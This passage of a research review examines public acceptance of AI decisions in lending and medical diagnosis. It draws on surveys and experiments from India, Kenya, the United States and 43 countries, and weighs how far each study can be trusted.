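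Some interviewees saw a human in the loop, someone who reviews the AI's output and can overrule it, as interference. This makes sense for anyone who turned to the AI to escape human officials, since a loan officer who takes bribes could demand one to overrule the AI. Yet human review is among the most common safeguards that regulators and developers propose for high-stakes decisions. The interviewees may be right to object to it at a particular bank, but removing the reviewer also removes the person best placed to notice when the AI is wrong.

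### How far the study can be trusted

The scenarios are a weak test of AI authority because the concept depends on people accepting AI without evidence. An imaginary system has no record of successes and failures, so anyone who accepts its decisions necessarily does so without evidence. The same person might ask a real lender awkward questions. The 79.2% therefore measures willingness to accept AI, but it does not show how many respondents would still accept AI if evidence were available and unfavourable. The interviews support the concept better because people gave reasons, and one of these, the belief that AI cannot be wrong, leaves no room for evidence.

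The participants also had nothing to lose, because they had not applied for the loans themselves, and this may have made them more forgiving. A study of people who had borrowed from India's instant-loan apps is therefore a useful companion to this one.

The sample also left out many Indians, because the survey used an online panel and excluded anyone who had never heard of AI. Awareness was still low years later. BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds* cites an October 2025 report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of people in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Awareness in India rose with internet use. People who have heard little about AI may have little or no faith in it, but they may still follow the advice of a health worker who trusts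 it.

Most of the researchers worked at Google, which develops and sells AI. Their commercial interest in reporting that the public welcomes AI is not a serious concern, because they treated that welcome as a danger. A bigger concern is that participants who know their interviewers build technology may politely praise it more than they would among friends.

Finally, Kapania and colleagues questioned people only in India. Their interviews show that the four attitudes exist there and that some people explain them by bad institutions or good experiences with other technology, but not that Indians defer to AI more than other people do. Interviewers in Manchester or Chicago might well find people who blame themselves when a computer rejects them. The Melbourne survey later compared countries, but its Indian respondents were mostly graduates, and it did not cover faith, forgiveness, self-blame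 or gratitude.

### Health workers in villages

Some later evidence concerns India's ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), whom an online panel would probably miss. These nearly one million community health workers are mostly women with a high-school education who support mothers and newborns in their own villages. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper on training ASHAs with AI role-play, summarises research that Okolo and colleagues did before today's chatbots existed. They found that ASHAs knew little about AI and were fairly open to it, but often treated its output as infallible. In a follow-up study, many misread even simple visual explanations of why an AI had made a diagnosis. This looks very much like the faith in AI that Kapania and colleagues described, but these workers make decisions about other people's health.

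But ASHAs can also tell good AI advice from bad to some extent. For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan sample chatbot answers and asked whether they would follow the advice. On questions with a clear answer in the official guidelines, they said they would follow 84.7% of the correct advice and 58.7% of the incorrect advice. A worker who follows more than half of the wrong advice on routine questions is still a danger to her patients. They were far less likely to follow wrong advice when the chatbot spoke in the voice of the health department than when it told stories about fellow ASHAs. The authority they gave the advice therefore depended partly on whose voice they heard, and not only on the fact that it came from AI.

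### Believing in AI without wanting to use it

In many Indian villages, the first person a patient sees has no formal medical training or practises a traditional system such as Ayurveda. Kumar, Rayal and colleagues (2025) surveyed 406 such practitioners who treat tuberculosis in two states for *Understanding Providers' Attitude Toward AI in India's Informal Health Care Sector*, and asked them about software that looks for signs of the disease in chest X-rays. Of the 288 whose answers they analysed, about 94% believed that AI could make diagnosis more accurate, but only 69% were willing to try it. The unwilling included more than a quarter of those who believed AI could improve accuracy.

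Kumar and colleagues found that willingness to use AI was higher in Gujarat (73%), where private healthcare is easier to reach, than in Jharkhand (58%), a poor state with few radiologists. If a shortage of doctors and equipment drives people towards AI, the difference should run the other way. One possible reason is that the software needs an X-ray to read, so it is of little use to a practitioner whose patients cannot easily get one, even though the shortage may make people want help.

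However, the comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers dropped respondents with missing answers, and answers were usually missing because the practitioner had no radiologist to rate. After the researchers also removed outliers, only 77 of the 162 people surveyed in Jharkhand remained. The analysis therefore left out many of the people with the fewest alternatives.

In Gujarat, practitioners who trusted their local radiologists more were less willing to try the AI, as one would expect if they saw it as a substitute for someone they were already happy with. In Jharkhand, those with more trust were more willing, but the evidence is statistically weak. The Gujarat result is also uncertain, because trust there averaged 4.85 out of 5, so a few dissatisfied practitioners could have produced it. Gujarat practitioners who were more confident in their own ability to diagnose tuberculosis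 were more willing to try the AI. They do not resemble the vulnerable users in Kapania's account, and may just have wanted another tool.

### Profession, religion and caste

National averages also don't show how Indians with similar levels of education disagree. Sengupta and colleagues recruited 192 students, 108 from a leading technology institute and 84 from a leading law school. The students read about the possible benefits and risks of six uses of AI, including skin cancer detection, facial recognition in the metro, hate speech filtering and software that helps judges decide on bail. They then rated their support from 1 to 5.

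The technology students were on average neutral or favourable towards every use of AI except the two in courts. The law students were on average unfavourable towards every use except cancer detection. Their written comments often concerned privacy, free speech and surveillance, and several cited the Indian Supreme Court's ruling on the right to privacy. These objections concern whether a system has the right to decide, so greater accuracy would not answer them. Legal training may teach people to question that right, though people who already question it may also be more likely to study law.

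Sengupta and colleagues also told half of the students that a public body had supplied the AI and the other half that a private company had. Support for every use except filtering hate speech was higher among students told that the supplier was public. Students were assigned to the two groups at random, so this difference must be due to the supplier. The result is slightly at odds with the idea that Indians turn to AI because their institutions have failed them, although students at elite institutes may have suffered less from those failures than most people. It is consistent with the Pew survey, in which, according to BOOM, nearly 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in any country surveyed.

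Support for some uses of AI varied with students' religion and caste. Hindu students were more supportive of facial recognition in metro stations than students of other religions. Few students from religious minorities explained their ratings of facial recognition, but all who did opposed it, and one pointed out that the justice system already treats minorities as criminals more often than others. Students from historically disadvantaged castes were more supportive of AI that filters hate speech, and several wrote about the need to curb it. Students from religious minorities and disadvantaged castes seem to have judged each system by whether it was more likely to protect people like them or be used against them.

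These differences are suggestive at best. The students were volunteers from two elite institutions, and comparing six uses of AI across several personal characteristics could easily produce one or two differences by chance. None of the six uses involved lending, where caste and religion might matter a great deal.

Indian city dwellers are also choosier about AI than the phrase "AI authority" suggests. Outlook Business describes a survey by the research company Forrester of about 1,500 people in India's big cities, 45% of whom thought AI a serious threat to society, compared with 36% of Australians and 28% of Singaporeans. An equal share of the urban Indians believed that AI is biased, a concern that was stronger among people who knew more about it. Trust depended heavily on the task. While 64% trusted AI to translate, fewer than 20% trusted it to assess applications, slightly less than in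 Australia or Singapore. The article does not specify what kinds of application people had in mind, but that share is far below the 76.2% who told Kapania and colleagues that they would accept an AI's decision on a loan.

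## Who accepts an algorithm's decision about a loan?

People who borrow through loan apps often accept harsh terms, but many do so because they need the money, not necessarily because they trust the app's judgement. In experiments, where nobody depends on the loan, people tend to prefer a human loan officer. A borrower may accept an automated decision because they believe it is right, because they need the money too badly to argue, or because they have no way to object. Only the first is deference to the algorithm. The 76% of respondents who would accept an AI's loan decision in the 2022 Indian survey could have had any of these reasons.

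### How an app scores someone without a credit history

Kenya leads Africa in digital lending, and 32% of its adults borrow from mobile-money providers, which let people hold and send money by phone. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes how Kenyan lenders build their credit scores, drawing on nine months Mwesigwa spent among start-ups and banks in Nairobi.

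The most valuable alternative data are the text messages on an applicant's phone. Anyone who pays with M-Pesa, Kenya's dominant mobile-money service, gets a text confirming each transaction. A loan app with permission to read these texts can reconstruct much of the person's account history. It extracts the names, dates and amounts, and sorts the payments into categories such as food, utilities and sports betting. Indian apps collect similar information. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists the data disclosed in the apps' privacy policies, including texts about money, the phone's model and storage, its network operator, and the applicant's photos and reference contacts.

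Data scientists turn these records into variables, such as income last month and income the month before. They could create hundreds of variables but usually keep fewer than 20. One large Kenyan bank uses logistic regression, which adds up the weighted variables to get a total, s, and estimates the probability of default as 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A new lender has no past loans to calculate the weights from, so experienced staff guess which characteristics indicate reliability, award points for them, and correct the formula once they see who repays. One start-up's first model relied mainly on how much money had passed through the applicant's accounts in six months, and only about 20% of borrowers repaid. People with plenty of money coming in did not mind small penalties, and many also owed several other lenders.

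First-time applicants who think a model refused them by mistake may well be right, because even established models are weak at judging new applicants. Lenders often measure these models with the Gini coefficient, which here is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a model that separates good and bad borrowers perfectly. A data scientist at a large bank told Mwesigwa that 0.6 was good for existing customers and 0.3 was decent for new applicants. If a model scores one person who will repay and one who will default, the chance that the person who will repay gets the better score is (1 + Gini) / 2. That is 80% for a Gini of 0.6 and 65% for a Gini of 0.3, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

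Lenders limit their losses by starting with small loans. The first may be as little as 500 shillings (about $4), and the limit rises as the borrower repays. Even so, a product manager at a Kenyan bank put the default rate among new mass-market customers at 20–30%, and reliable customers have to cover those losses.

Some mistakes come from assuming that a phone or number has only ever had one user. One start-up treated applicants as riskier if other people had borrowed using the same phone, although rural and poorer Kenyans often share phones. Phone companies also reassign disused numbers, so a new owner can inherit the previous owner's default and sometimes the resulting blacklisting. Applicants who see only the refusal have little chance of guessing the cause.

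Lenders cannot easily fix wrong refusals by loosening their scoring. Kenya's government launched the Hustler Fund in 2022 to lend to people whom other lenders had turned away, and its scoring ignored betting and account turnover. A civil rights group later reported default rates as high as 68.3%. But the president had announced that defaulters would not be listed with credit bureaus, so the scoring may not be the main cause of the defaults.

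### Grateful borrowers in India

Ramesh and colleagues interviewed 29 people on low and middle incomes, mostly in Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, who had used instant-loan apps. They included tailors, drivers, carpenters and restaurant workers, and all had lost a significant part of their income during the COVID-19 pandemic. The apps lend small sums for 15 days to six months.

Borrowers saw the app loans as a "boon", largely because the alternatives were bad. Banks wanted guarantors, home visits and documents that several borrowers did not have. A local moneylender charged one borrower 500 rupees in interest on a one-month loan of 2,000 rupees, whereas an app charged 300 and allowed three months. The moneylender also harassed the borrower for repayment. Asking relatives for money was humiliating. When one woman asked hers for help with her child's education, they told her to move the child to a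 free public school. Another woman got money from an app within five minutes.

Borrowers were grateful to the lender and felt they owed it more than the money. They thought someone who had helped them in a crisis was entitled to set the terms, and several had clicked "I agree" without trying to understand them. To get a first loan of 500 rupees, one borrower accepted the prospect of legal action, home visits and a penalty of eight rupees a day (1.6% of the loan).

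Borrowers gave up personal data in the same spirit. Several apps requested access to photos, contacts, location and messages, and borrowers saw this as a test of honesty, reasoning that someone who meant to repay had nothing to fear. One woman worried about hacking but needed the money, and compared handing over her data to pledging gold for a gold loan. The comparison is a good one because some lenders did use such data to force people to repay, although borrowers can't take back a copied contact list at the end of the loan as they would their gold.

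The apps often deducted fees of 20–25% before paying out and charged interest of 15–35%. With a 25% deduction, someone who borrows 10,000 rupees receives 7,500 but owes 10,000 plus interest. One borrower defended the high fees, saying the company had to pay its staff.

Some of the 29 borrowed from abusive lenders, who pursued debts as small as 2,000 rupees ($27). Debt collectors called repeatedly, made threats and sent borrowers' details to their friends and relatives. One man lost friends and his job, and attempted suicide. Yet very few of the people interviewed criticised the apps.

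Borrowers often blamed themselves when they were refused a loan. When an app refused one woman without explanation, she assumed she had made a typing mistake, because she was sure that anyone who looked at her tax records would lend to her. She thought the refusal was wrong, but it did not occur to her that the lender might be at fault. Another borrower took a rejection as a sign that such apps were not for people like them, and felt they should stop applying. If the rejection was a mistake, this borrower missed out on any later loans as well as the first.

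Some borrowers kept using apps whose judgement they doubted. One woman guessed that women got lower borrowing limits because they earned less and used their phones differently, so she borrowed through her husband's phone and advised a friend to do the same. A dark-skinned borrower called the lenders thieves but the app a friend in need, and praised it for ignoring caste, religion and skin colour. The same borrower also talked about lightening their face in a photo editor in case the software treated dark skin differently.

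Interviews can bring out all three reasons for acceptance, because people explain themselves. Need is the clearest reason in these interviews, but Ramesh and colleagues chose to study people in financial difficulty, so their sample can't show how common it is among all borrowers. The sample also left out anyone who had read the list of permissions and decided against the app. Several participants hoped the researchers would pass on their thanks to the lenders, which may have led them to describe the lenders more favourably.

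While some Indians blame themselves for a bad decision, others complain. In a Reuters report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, the founder of an Indian consumer rights group expressed surprise at the number of complaints about digital lenders. Most concerned harassment or misuse of data by unauthorised lenders, but some were about unexplained refusals.

### Illegal apps and the cost of borrowing

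In 2021 a working group of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, found that more than half of the 1,100 lending apps available to Indian Android users were operating illegally, without a registered lender behind them. The group also found that 30% of lending apps asked for access to the camera and location, and 21% for access to contacts, according to the online magazine Bot Populi. The count of illegal apps is five years old, so it is a poor guide to how many are in use today.

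Whether borrowers trust the algorithm may hardly matter when the lender is illegal, because a company that can frighten people into paying has little need for an accurate score. Bot Populi describes a woman it calls Kavita, who borrowed through an app in July 2021 and repaid the loan within the seven days allowed. Nearly six months later, the company demanded another 8,500 rupees ($113), told the 350 contacts in her phone that she was a fraudster, and sent a faked nude picture of her to two of them. She paid, although she did not owe the money, and then went to the police, who found no company at its registered address. In the lender's records she would look like any other customer who had paid, so repayment figures cannot be used to identify borrowers who had no way to object.

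Another borrower, whom the magazine calls Prabhu, took a seven-day loan of 3,000 rupees, from which the app deducted 600 in charges. If he owed the full 3,000, he paid 25% on the 2,400 he received, or 1,300% a year without compounding. CGAP's *Digital Consumer Credit in India* estimates that Indian apps charge between 360% and 1,200% a year, which is believable given Prabhu's loan. CGAP, which studies finance for poor people, adds that the central bank's complaint procedure requires particular formats that are hard to follow, so borrowers often complain on social media instead.

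Legal lenders can cause hardship too. When CGAP surveyed digital borrowers by phone in 2018, more than half of those in Kenya and Tanzania said they had repaid late, and 12% in Kenya and 31% in Tanzania had defaulted. To repay a loan, 20% of the Kenyans and 9% of the Tanzanians had cut back on food. Many also said they had not fully understood the costs, so they had accepted the terms without an informed judgement that they were fair. By 2020, according to Mwesigwa and colleagues, Kenya's credit bureaus had listed more than 2.6 million people as defaulters, and about 15% of them owed less than $2.

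However, some gratitude towards loan apps is justified. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), a randomised evaluation of a Nigerian app that scores applicants from their phone data, found that the loans improved how people felt about their lives. Only 7% of the loans ended in default, although 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. The second figure is higher because people borrow repeatedly, and it is a better guide to how many get into difficulty. In *The Gendered Algorithm*, Smith (2025) finds that both men and women using one Kenyan lender's app reported benefits. People wrongly refused by such an app miss out on these benefits and may have to go back to the moneylender.

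### Approvals, refusals and human loan officers

Researchers can remove the influence of a borrower's need for money by asking people about hypothetical loans. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how people react when a company accepts or rejects their application, such as for a loan or membership. The researchers told participants, at random, that either an algorithm or an employee had made the decision, then asked what they thought of the company.

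Participants thought less well of a company when an algorithm had accepted them than when an employee had. After a rejection, who had decided mattered much less. *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that most managers surveyed had instead expected customers to mind being turned down by an algorithm but not to care who had approved them.

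Yalcin and colleagues explain the pattern by how people assign credit and blame. An applicant can take an employee's approval as recognition of her merits, which is harder when a formula has processed her like everyone else. After a refusal, she wants to protect her self-respect, and she can blame a formula as easily as a person. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?* describes one of the studies, which indirectly supports this explanation. People who had applied to a country club felt better about the club when a person called Sam had accepted them than when a robot had. An algorithm with a cartoon face and the name Sam produced about the same reaction as the person.

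Yalcin's participants blamed whoever had refused them, unlike the applicants in India who blamed themselves, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. The Indian woman who suspected a typing mistake also protected her belief that she was creditworthy, though she lost some confidence with technology. Unlike participants in an experiment, she had hoped for a real loan from a lender she might need again, which gave her a reason to avoid blaming it.

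Yalcin's studies measured how people felt about a decision they couldn't change, but not whether they accepted it. The studies don't show whether people thought the decision was correct or would have appealed if they could. Someone slightly less pleased with an automated approval will still take the money. A customer can resent a bank while conceding that it was right to refuse her, or like a bank that has made a mistake in her favour.

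Rotterdam School of Management (2022), where two of the researchers worked, reports that telling people a human was monitoring the algorithm did not make them like its approvals any better. It also reports that people who were not told who had made the decision assumed it was a human. Some borrowers may therefore have accepted or resented a decision without knowing that an algorithm had made it.

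People tend to prefer human decisions to algorithmic ones when they compare the two directly. Xu and Qi, in *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, found that bank customers generally preferred the decisions of loan officers, whom they considered more humane and trustworthy. This is compatible with Yalcin's results, because a person can prefer a human judge beforehand and still be equally annoyed by a refusal from a human or an algorithm.

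Xu and Qi also found that customers accepted the algorithm more readily when they could understand how it reached its decision and when it had a friendly interface. An explanation may help an applicant notice that the lender has the wrong figure for her income, but a friendly interface does not, and it could make her as willing to accept a wrong refusal as a right one. Both features would look like improvements in an experiment that measured only acceptance.

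### Which data seem fair

People's views of a lending algorithm also depend on what information it uses. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, ran an experiment with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, in which participants could move money away from banks that used algorithms to decide on loans. CDEI's *Public attitudes on the fair use of data and algorithms in finance* (2020) reports that participants moved twice as much on average when they learned that the algorithm used social media or proxy data, meaning information that indirectly reveals a protected characteristic such as sex.

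Women appeared to punish the bank that used proxies for sex more heavily than men did, but the evidence for this difference is inconclusive. Participants also considered an algorithm fairer when they thought it was more accurate. The study is some of the best evidence that people judge the merits of automated lending, because participants expressed their disapproval with money. But they did not need a loan, and they could punish a bank at will, which applicants usually can't do.

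British participants thus penalised lenders for using the kind of data that Indian borrowers handed over. This difference may not be cultural, because the two groups were in very different positions. The Indian woman who compared her data to gold was also uneasy about the exchange, but went ahead because she needed the money. Finding out how far attitudes differ between the two countries would require asking people in similar financial circumstances, which neither study did.

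People who might face such decisions often want lenders to use only information that seems relevant. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), one participant thought an AI should consider savings and salary, but not gender, telephone or the purpose of the loan. Another did not mind the AI knowing an applicant's gender, as long as two applicants who differed only in gender got the same result. *I think this is fair* (2025) describes similar research with 30 people without training in AI, 14 of whom had applied for a loan. They also disagreed about how to assess fairness. Such studies can show whether people think a decision is right, but not whether they would accept a wrong one to get the money.

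Judging applicants by their savings and salary would shut out many of the people loan apps are supposed to help, though the wish to do so is understandable. A market trader who is paid in cash and has no bank account may have no record of either, and her phone may hold the only evidence that she pays her bills. She could be refused automatically under a rule that seems fair to salaried people.

Treating otherwise identical applicants equally does not guarantee a fair result either. Smith argues that algorithms that ignore gender can still favour financial and digital habits that are more common among men. For example, if men on average make more transactions by phone, a model that rewards phone transactions will give them higher scores without using their sex. The Indian woman suspected something similar when she applied through her husband's phone, but she had no way to check.

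In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They were more willing to see the explanations when these were purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographic details, which suggests that they had preferred not to know about the discrimination.

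## Who accepts an AI diagnosis?

In both rich and developing countries, most patients welcome AI that helps a doctor diagnose them, but very few want AI to diagnose them without one. Other findings are less consistent, because patients' answers depend heavily on which alternatives researchers offer them.

### Patients in 43 countries

The largest international survey of patients is *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025). Between February and November 2023, 13,806 patients, about half of them in radiology departments, filled in a questionnaire that staff at 74 hospitals handed out or left in waiting rooms. This was a convenience sample of whoever was there and willing, and it leaves out people who cannot read a questionnaire or never reach a hospital.

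In one question, patients had to assume that an AI was about as accurate as doctors and choose one of five ways of reaching a diagnosis. The researchers report results separately for the Global North (roughly, rich countries) and the Global South (roughly, developing countries).

| Who should make the diagnosis | All patients | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% | 7.1% | 5.7% |
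| AI and doctors together, doctors decide | 72.9% | 75.3% | 68.6% |
| AI and doctors together, with equal authority | 13.6% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| AI and doctors together, AI decides | 2.5% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| AI alone | 4.4% | 2.6% | 7.7% |

Patients in the Global South were about three times as likely as those in the Global North to want AI to diagnose alone, but 92% of them still wanted a doctor to take part. Preferences also varied within the South. In Asia, 7.1% of patients chose AI alone, compared with only 3.5% in Africa and South America, which is not much more than in Europe (2.6%).

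These shares are very different from the 73% of Indian respondents who told Kapania and colleagues that they would accept an AI's diagnosis. Those respondents rated an AI diagnosis by itself, while the hospital patients compared it with four alternatives, so the hospital figures measure preference rather than acceptance. Someone who finds an AI diagnosis moderately acceptable may still prefer a doctor.

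Wanting the doctor to decide isn't necessarily under-acceptance, even when the AI is equally accurate, because a doctor and an AI that make different mistakes can do better together than either would alone. This requires the doctor to be able to tell which of them is wrong, an ability that trials have tested by giving doctors deliberately wrong AI advice. The preference of the 6.6% who wanted doctors to work alone is harder to defend, since they turned down an equally accurate second opinion.

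### A more divided South

Patients in the South had only slightly more favourable general attitudes to AI in medicine than those in the North, but more of them held extreme views. One in four gave the most positive or most negative answer available, compared with 15% in the North.

| Answer | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely negative about AI in medicine | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Extremely positive about AI in medicine | 13.5% | 21.9% |
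| Rather or extremely positive about AI in medicine | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision | 38.7% | 50.4% |
| Positive about AI as a second opinion for doctors | 72.4% | 60.3% |
| Positive about certified AI diagnosing cancer | 56.9% | 50.7% |
| Would use AI for severe diseases as well as milder ones | 37.0% | 28.6% |

Which region looks more accepting therefore depends on the question asked. Southern patients were more willing to trust AI with a vital decision, but fewer of them liked the idea of AI as a doctor's second opinion or would extend its use to severe diseases. These mixed answers count against a general faith in AI across the developing world.

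A habit of choosing the ends of a scale could explain the extra extreme answers, but not the higher support for AI working alone, because fewer patients in the South chose "doctors alone", which was at the other end of that list.

The regional figures are only a rough guide. Busch and colleagues did not adjust them for differences between the patients, and the Southern patients were much younger, with a median age of 39 against 54, and nearly twice as likely never to have heard of AI. The researchers also warn against comparing countries, because differences between hospitals accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers. A few hospitals with patients unusually keen on AI or hostile to it could move a whole region's average.

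### The wording of the questions

Some of the questions asked patients to rate AI that came with a guarantee of quality: "certified" software that diagnoses cancer, and a "highly accurate" AI that makes a vital decision. Patients who accept these systems are not granting AI authority in Kapania's sense, because they have been told that the system is good. Only 44% had much or very much trust in AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis when the question included no such assurance, compared with 55% who were positive about certified AI diagnosing cancer.

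The survey's most favourable result, that 71% of patients would rather visit a hospital or practice that uses AI, is also partly due to how the question was asked. Only 58% were positive about AI in medicine generally, but a third gave a neutral answer to that question. The question about hospitals had no neutral answer, so those patients had to choose a side. Busch and colleagues suggest that patients may see AI as a sign of a modern hospital, but the lack of a neutral answer is a simpler explanation.

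Similarly, 70% of the patients preferred an AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not. But they had to choose between "a high degree of accuracy" and "a higher accuracy", without any numbers. Someone might well give up one percentage point of accuracy for an explanation, but not ten.

### Which patients are more accepting?

Men were slightly more positive about AI in medicine than women (59% against 56%). Age and education had no statistically significant association with general attitudes, although older patients worried more about losing contact with their doctors. Busch and colleagues describe young, healthy men as the most positive group, but their analysis supports this better for health and gender than for youth.

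Health made a much bigger difference. Among patients who described their health as very poor, 56% had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health. If this is right, the people most likely to need a diagnosis are the least willing to get it from an AI. The researchers suggest that long illness can lead to depression and bad experiences of healthcare, and that both may make people more negative about new technology.

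However, only about 200 patients said their health was very poor, and some of them may have ticked that box carelessly. The published results list the answers to the questions about health and AI from worst to best. If the questionnaire used the same order, anyone who ticked the first box every time would count as both very sick and extremely hostile to AI.

Patients who said they knew more about AI were more positive about it. Of about 200 self-described experts, 83% were positive, compared with 38% of those who had never heard of AI. People who build AI for a living have reasons besides knowledge to think well of it, and the survey results cannot be used to separate those reasons from the effect of knowledge.

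### Uniqueness neglect

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argue that patients prefer a human to an equally good machine mainly because of uniqueness neglect, the fear of being treated as just another case. In their experiments, people were less likely to use a medical service when an AI provided it, and would pay less for it. They also gave less weight to differences in quality between providers when one was an AI, so an improvement in an AI's accuracy may attract fewer patients than the same improvement in a doctor's. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don’t Patients Trust It?*, the services ranged from skin-cancer screening to pacemaker surgery, and participants preferred a human even when that meant a greater risk of a wrong diagnosis or a complication.

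Longoni and colleagues found that participants who considered themselves more unique resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a human's decision, or when participants were thinking about care for somebody else.

The last result suggests that participants thought AI was good enough for other patients but not for themselves, and they can't all be right. An AI that correctly diagnoses 90% of patients will also correctly diagnose about 90% of those who feel exceptional, unless whatever makes them exceptional affects the diagnosis. Sometimes it does, as with a rare combination of diseases, but people probably overestimate how unusual they are. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* describes the same mistake in moral assessment, where people underestimated how many others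 shared their moral profile and so expected an AI to misjudge them.

Uniqueness neglect makes AI less attractive, but patients may still choose it. Critics who reanalysed the data found that participants clearly preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that patients weigh their dislike of AI against other factors, such as cost and performance, so a big enough advantage can outweigh it.

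Two of the same researchers also contributed to a rival explanation. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge argue that people resist medical AI because it seems like a black box, while they overestimate how well they understand how doctors decide. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. A patient who feels exceptional needs evidence that the system works for people like her, and an explanation of its reasoning may not provide that.

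### A specialist or an AI clinic?

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) tested several possible remedies in one large experiment, reported in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*. In January and February 2021, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,675 American adults for the study, deliberately including many Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents. Participants imagined that their family doctor suspected either leukaemia or sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night. They had to choose between Dr Williams, a specialist, and Med-X, a clinic where a nurse takes samples and an AI does all the analysis, because their insurance would cover only one.

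After weighting to match the US population, 47.1% of Robertson's participants chose the AI clinic. In Busch's survey, only 5.8% of North American patients wanted AI to diagnose alone, but they could also choose a doctor and an AI together. Robertson's participants didn't have that option, although the scenario they were given still involved their family doctor.

The researchers randomly varied eight details of the story. The table shows how each one affected the odds of choosing the AI clinic (the number of people who chose it for each person who chose the specialist).

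| Detail | Change in the odds of choosing AI |
|---|---|
| The doctor says studies have proved the AI more accurate than specialists | +48% |
| A counsellor at the AI clinic spends 45 minutes listening to the patient | +27% |
| The doctor recommends the AI clinic to all patients and has appointments ready | +25% |
| The AI tailors its advice using 36 measurements of the patient | +11% (not significant) |
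| The AI's design and testing guard against racial bias | +10% (not significant) |
| The AI's design and testing guard against financial bias | +10% (not significant) |
| The illness is sleep apnoea instead of leukaemia | −2% (not significant) |
| The doctor promises to explain the results and build them into a final opinion | −12% (not significant) |

Around the average of 47% who chose the AI, a 48% increase in the odds is a rise of only about 10 percentage points, from roughly 42% to 52%. Nearly half of the people who heard that the AI was more accurate than specialists still chose the specialist. If they believed what the doctor had told them, this is under-acceptance, which could be fatal with leukaemia.

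The doctor's recommendation persuaded about half as many people as the evidence of accuracy did. It came with the nurse's confirmation that appointments were available, so the experiment can't show whether the advice or the convenience persuaded them. Like a lender's friendly interface, the recommendation and the counsellor could persuade patients to choose a bad AI clinic as easily as a good one. A real doctor may have more influence, as Robertson and colleagues suspect, because a frightened patient relies on her doctor more than a survey respondent relies on a hypothetical one.

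Two of these results are hard to reconcile with Longoni's. Describing the AI's advice as tailored to the patient made little difference, although personalised care had removed the resistance in the earlier experiments. Keeping the doctor involved did not help either, which Robertson and colleagues call their most surprising finding. However, the doctor promised to explain the results "from either clinic", so the doctor's involvement gave participants no particular reason to switch to the AI.

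Other evidence also casts doubt on the idea that adding a doctor removes the resistance. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2,280 participants read scenarios in which patients received identical medical advice, attributed to a doctor, an AI or both. Participants rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to an AI, with or without a doctor. Patients may therefore think less of a doctor who uses AI, even if they want a doctor to supervise it.

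### Politics, religion and ethnicity in the American experiment

Political conservatives and people who considered religion important were each less likely to choose the AI clinic, by roughly ten percentage points. More educated people were more likely to choose it, and older people were slightly less likely. Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona. Several mentioned their belief in God, and some were confident that God would work through human doctors, so they would not see a more accurate machine as a substitute.

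Black respondents had 27% lower odds of choosing AI than White respondents, and Native Americans had 37% higher odds. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Black patients' distrust of American medicine may carry over to AI, but call the Native American result a puzzle. Neither difference was statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for trust in doctors, hospitals and AI companies. Black respondents were more likely than White ones to trust AI companies (57% against 49%), which partly offset their reluctance. The adjustment removes this offset by comparing people with equal trust, so the 27% figure overstates how differently the two groups chose.

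How the doctor presented the choice also seemed to matter more to some groups than others. The recommendation had a clear effect among Hispanic and Asian respondents but not among White, Black or Native American ones. Evidence of accuracy did not increase acceptance at all among Native American respondents. But with five groups and so many details, a few such differences would probably appear by chance.

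### More recent surveys of patients

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, reviewed 61 studies found in searches up to December 2025. In most of them, age and gender made no significant difference to whether patients accepted AI. Patients with previous experience of AI were more accepting, while the effects of education and severity of illness varied between studies. The finding on age is consistent with the hospital survey, and the review suggests that demographics are a poor guide to how a patient will react.

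Patients' expectations were more informative. Believing that the AI would work well made patients more willing to accept it in 31 studies, and misconceptions or prejudice about it made them less willing in 28. The review also lists 40 ways to make patients more accepting. One is to show them successful cases, though even a poor system has some successes.

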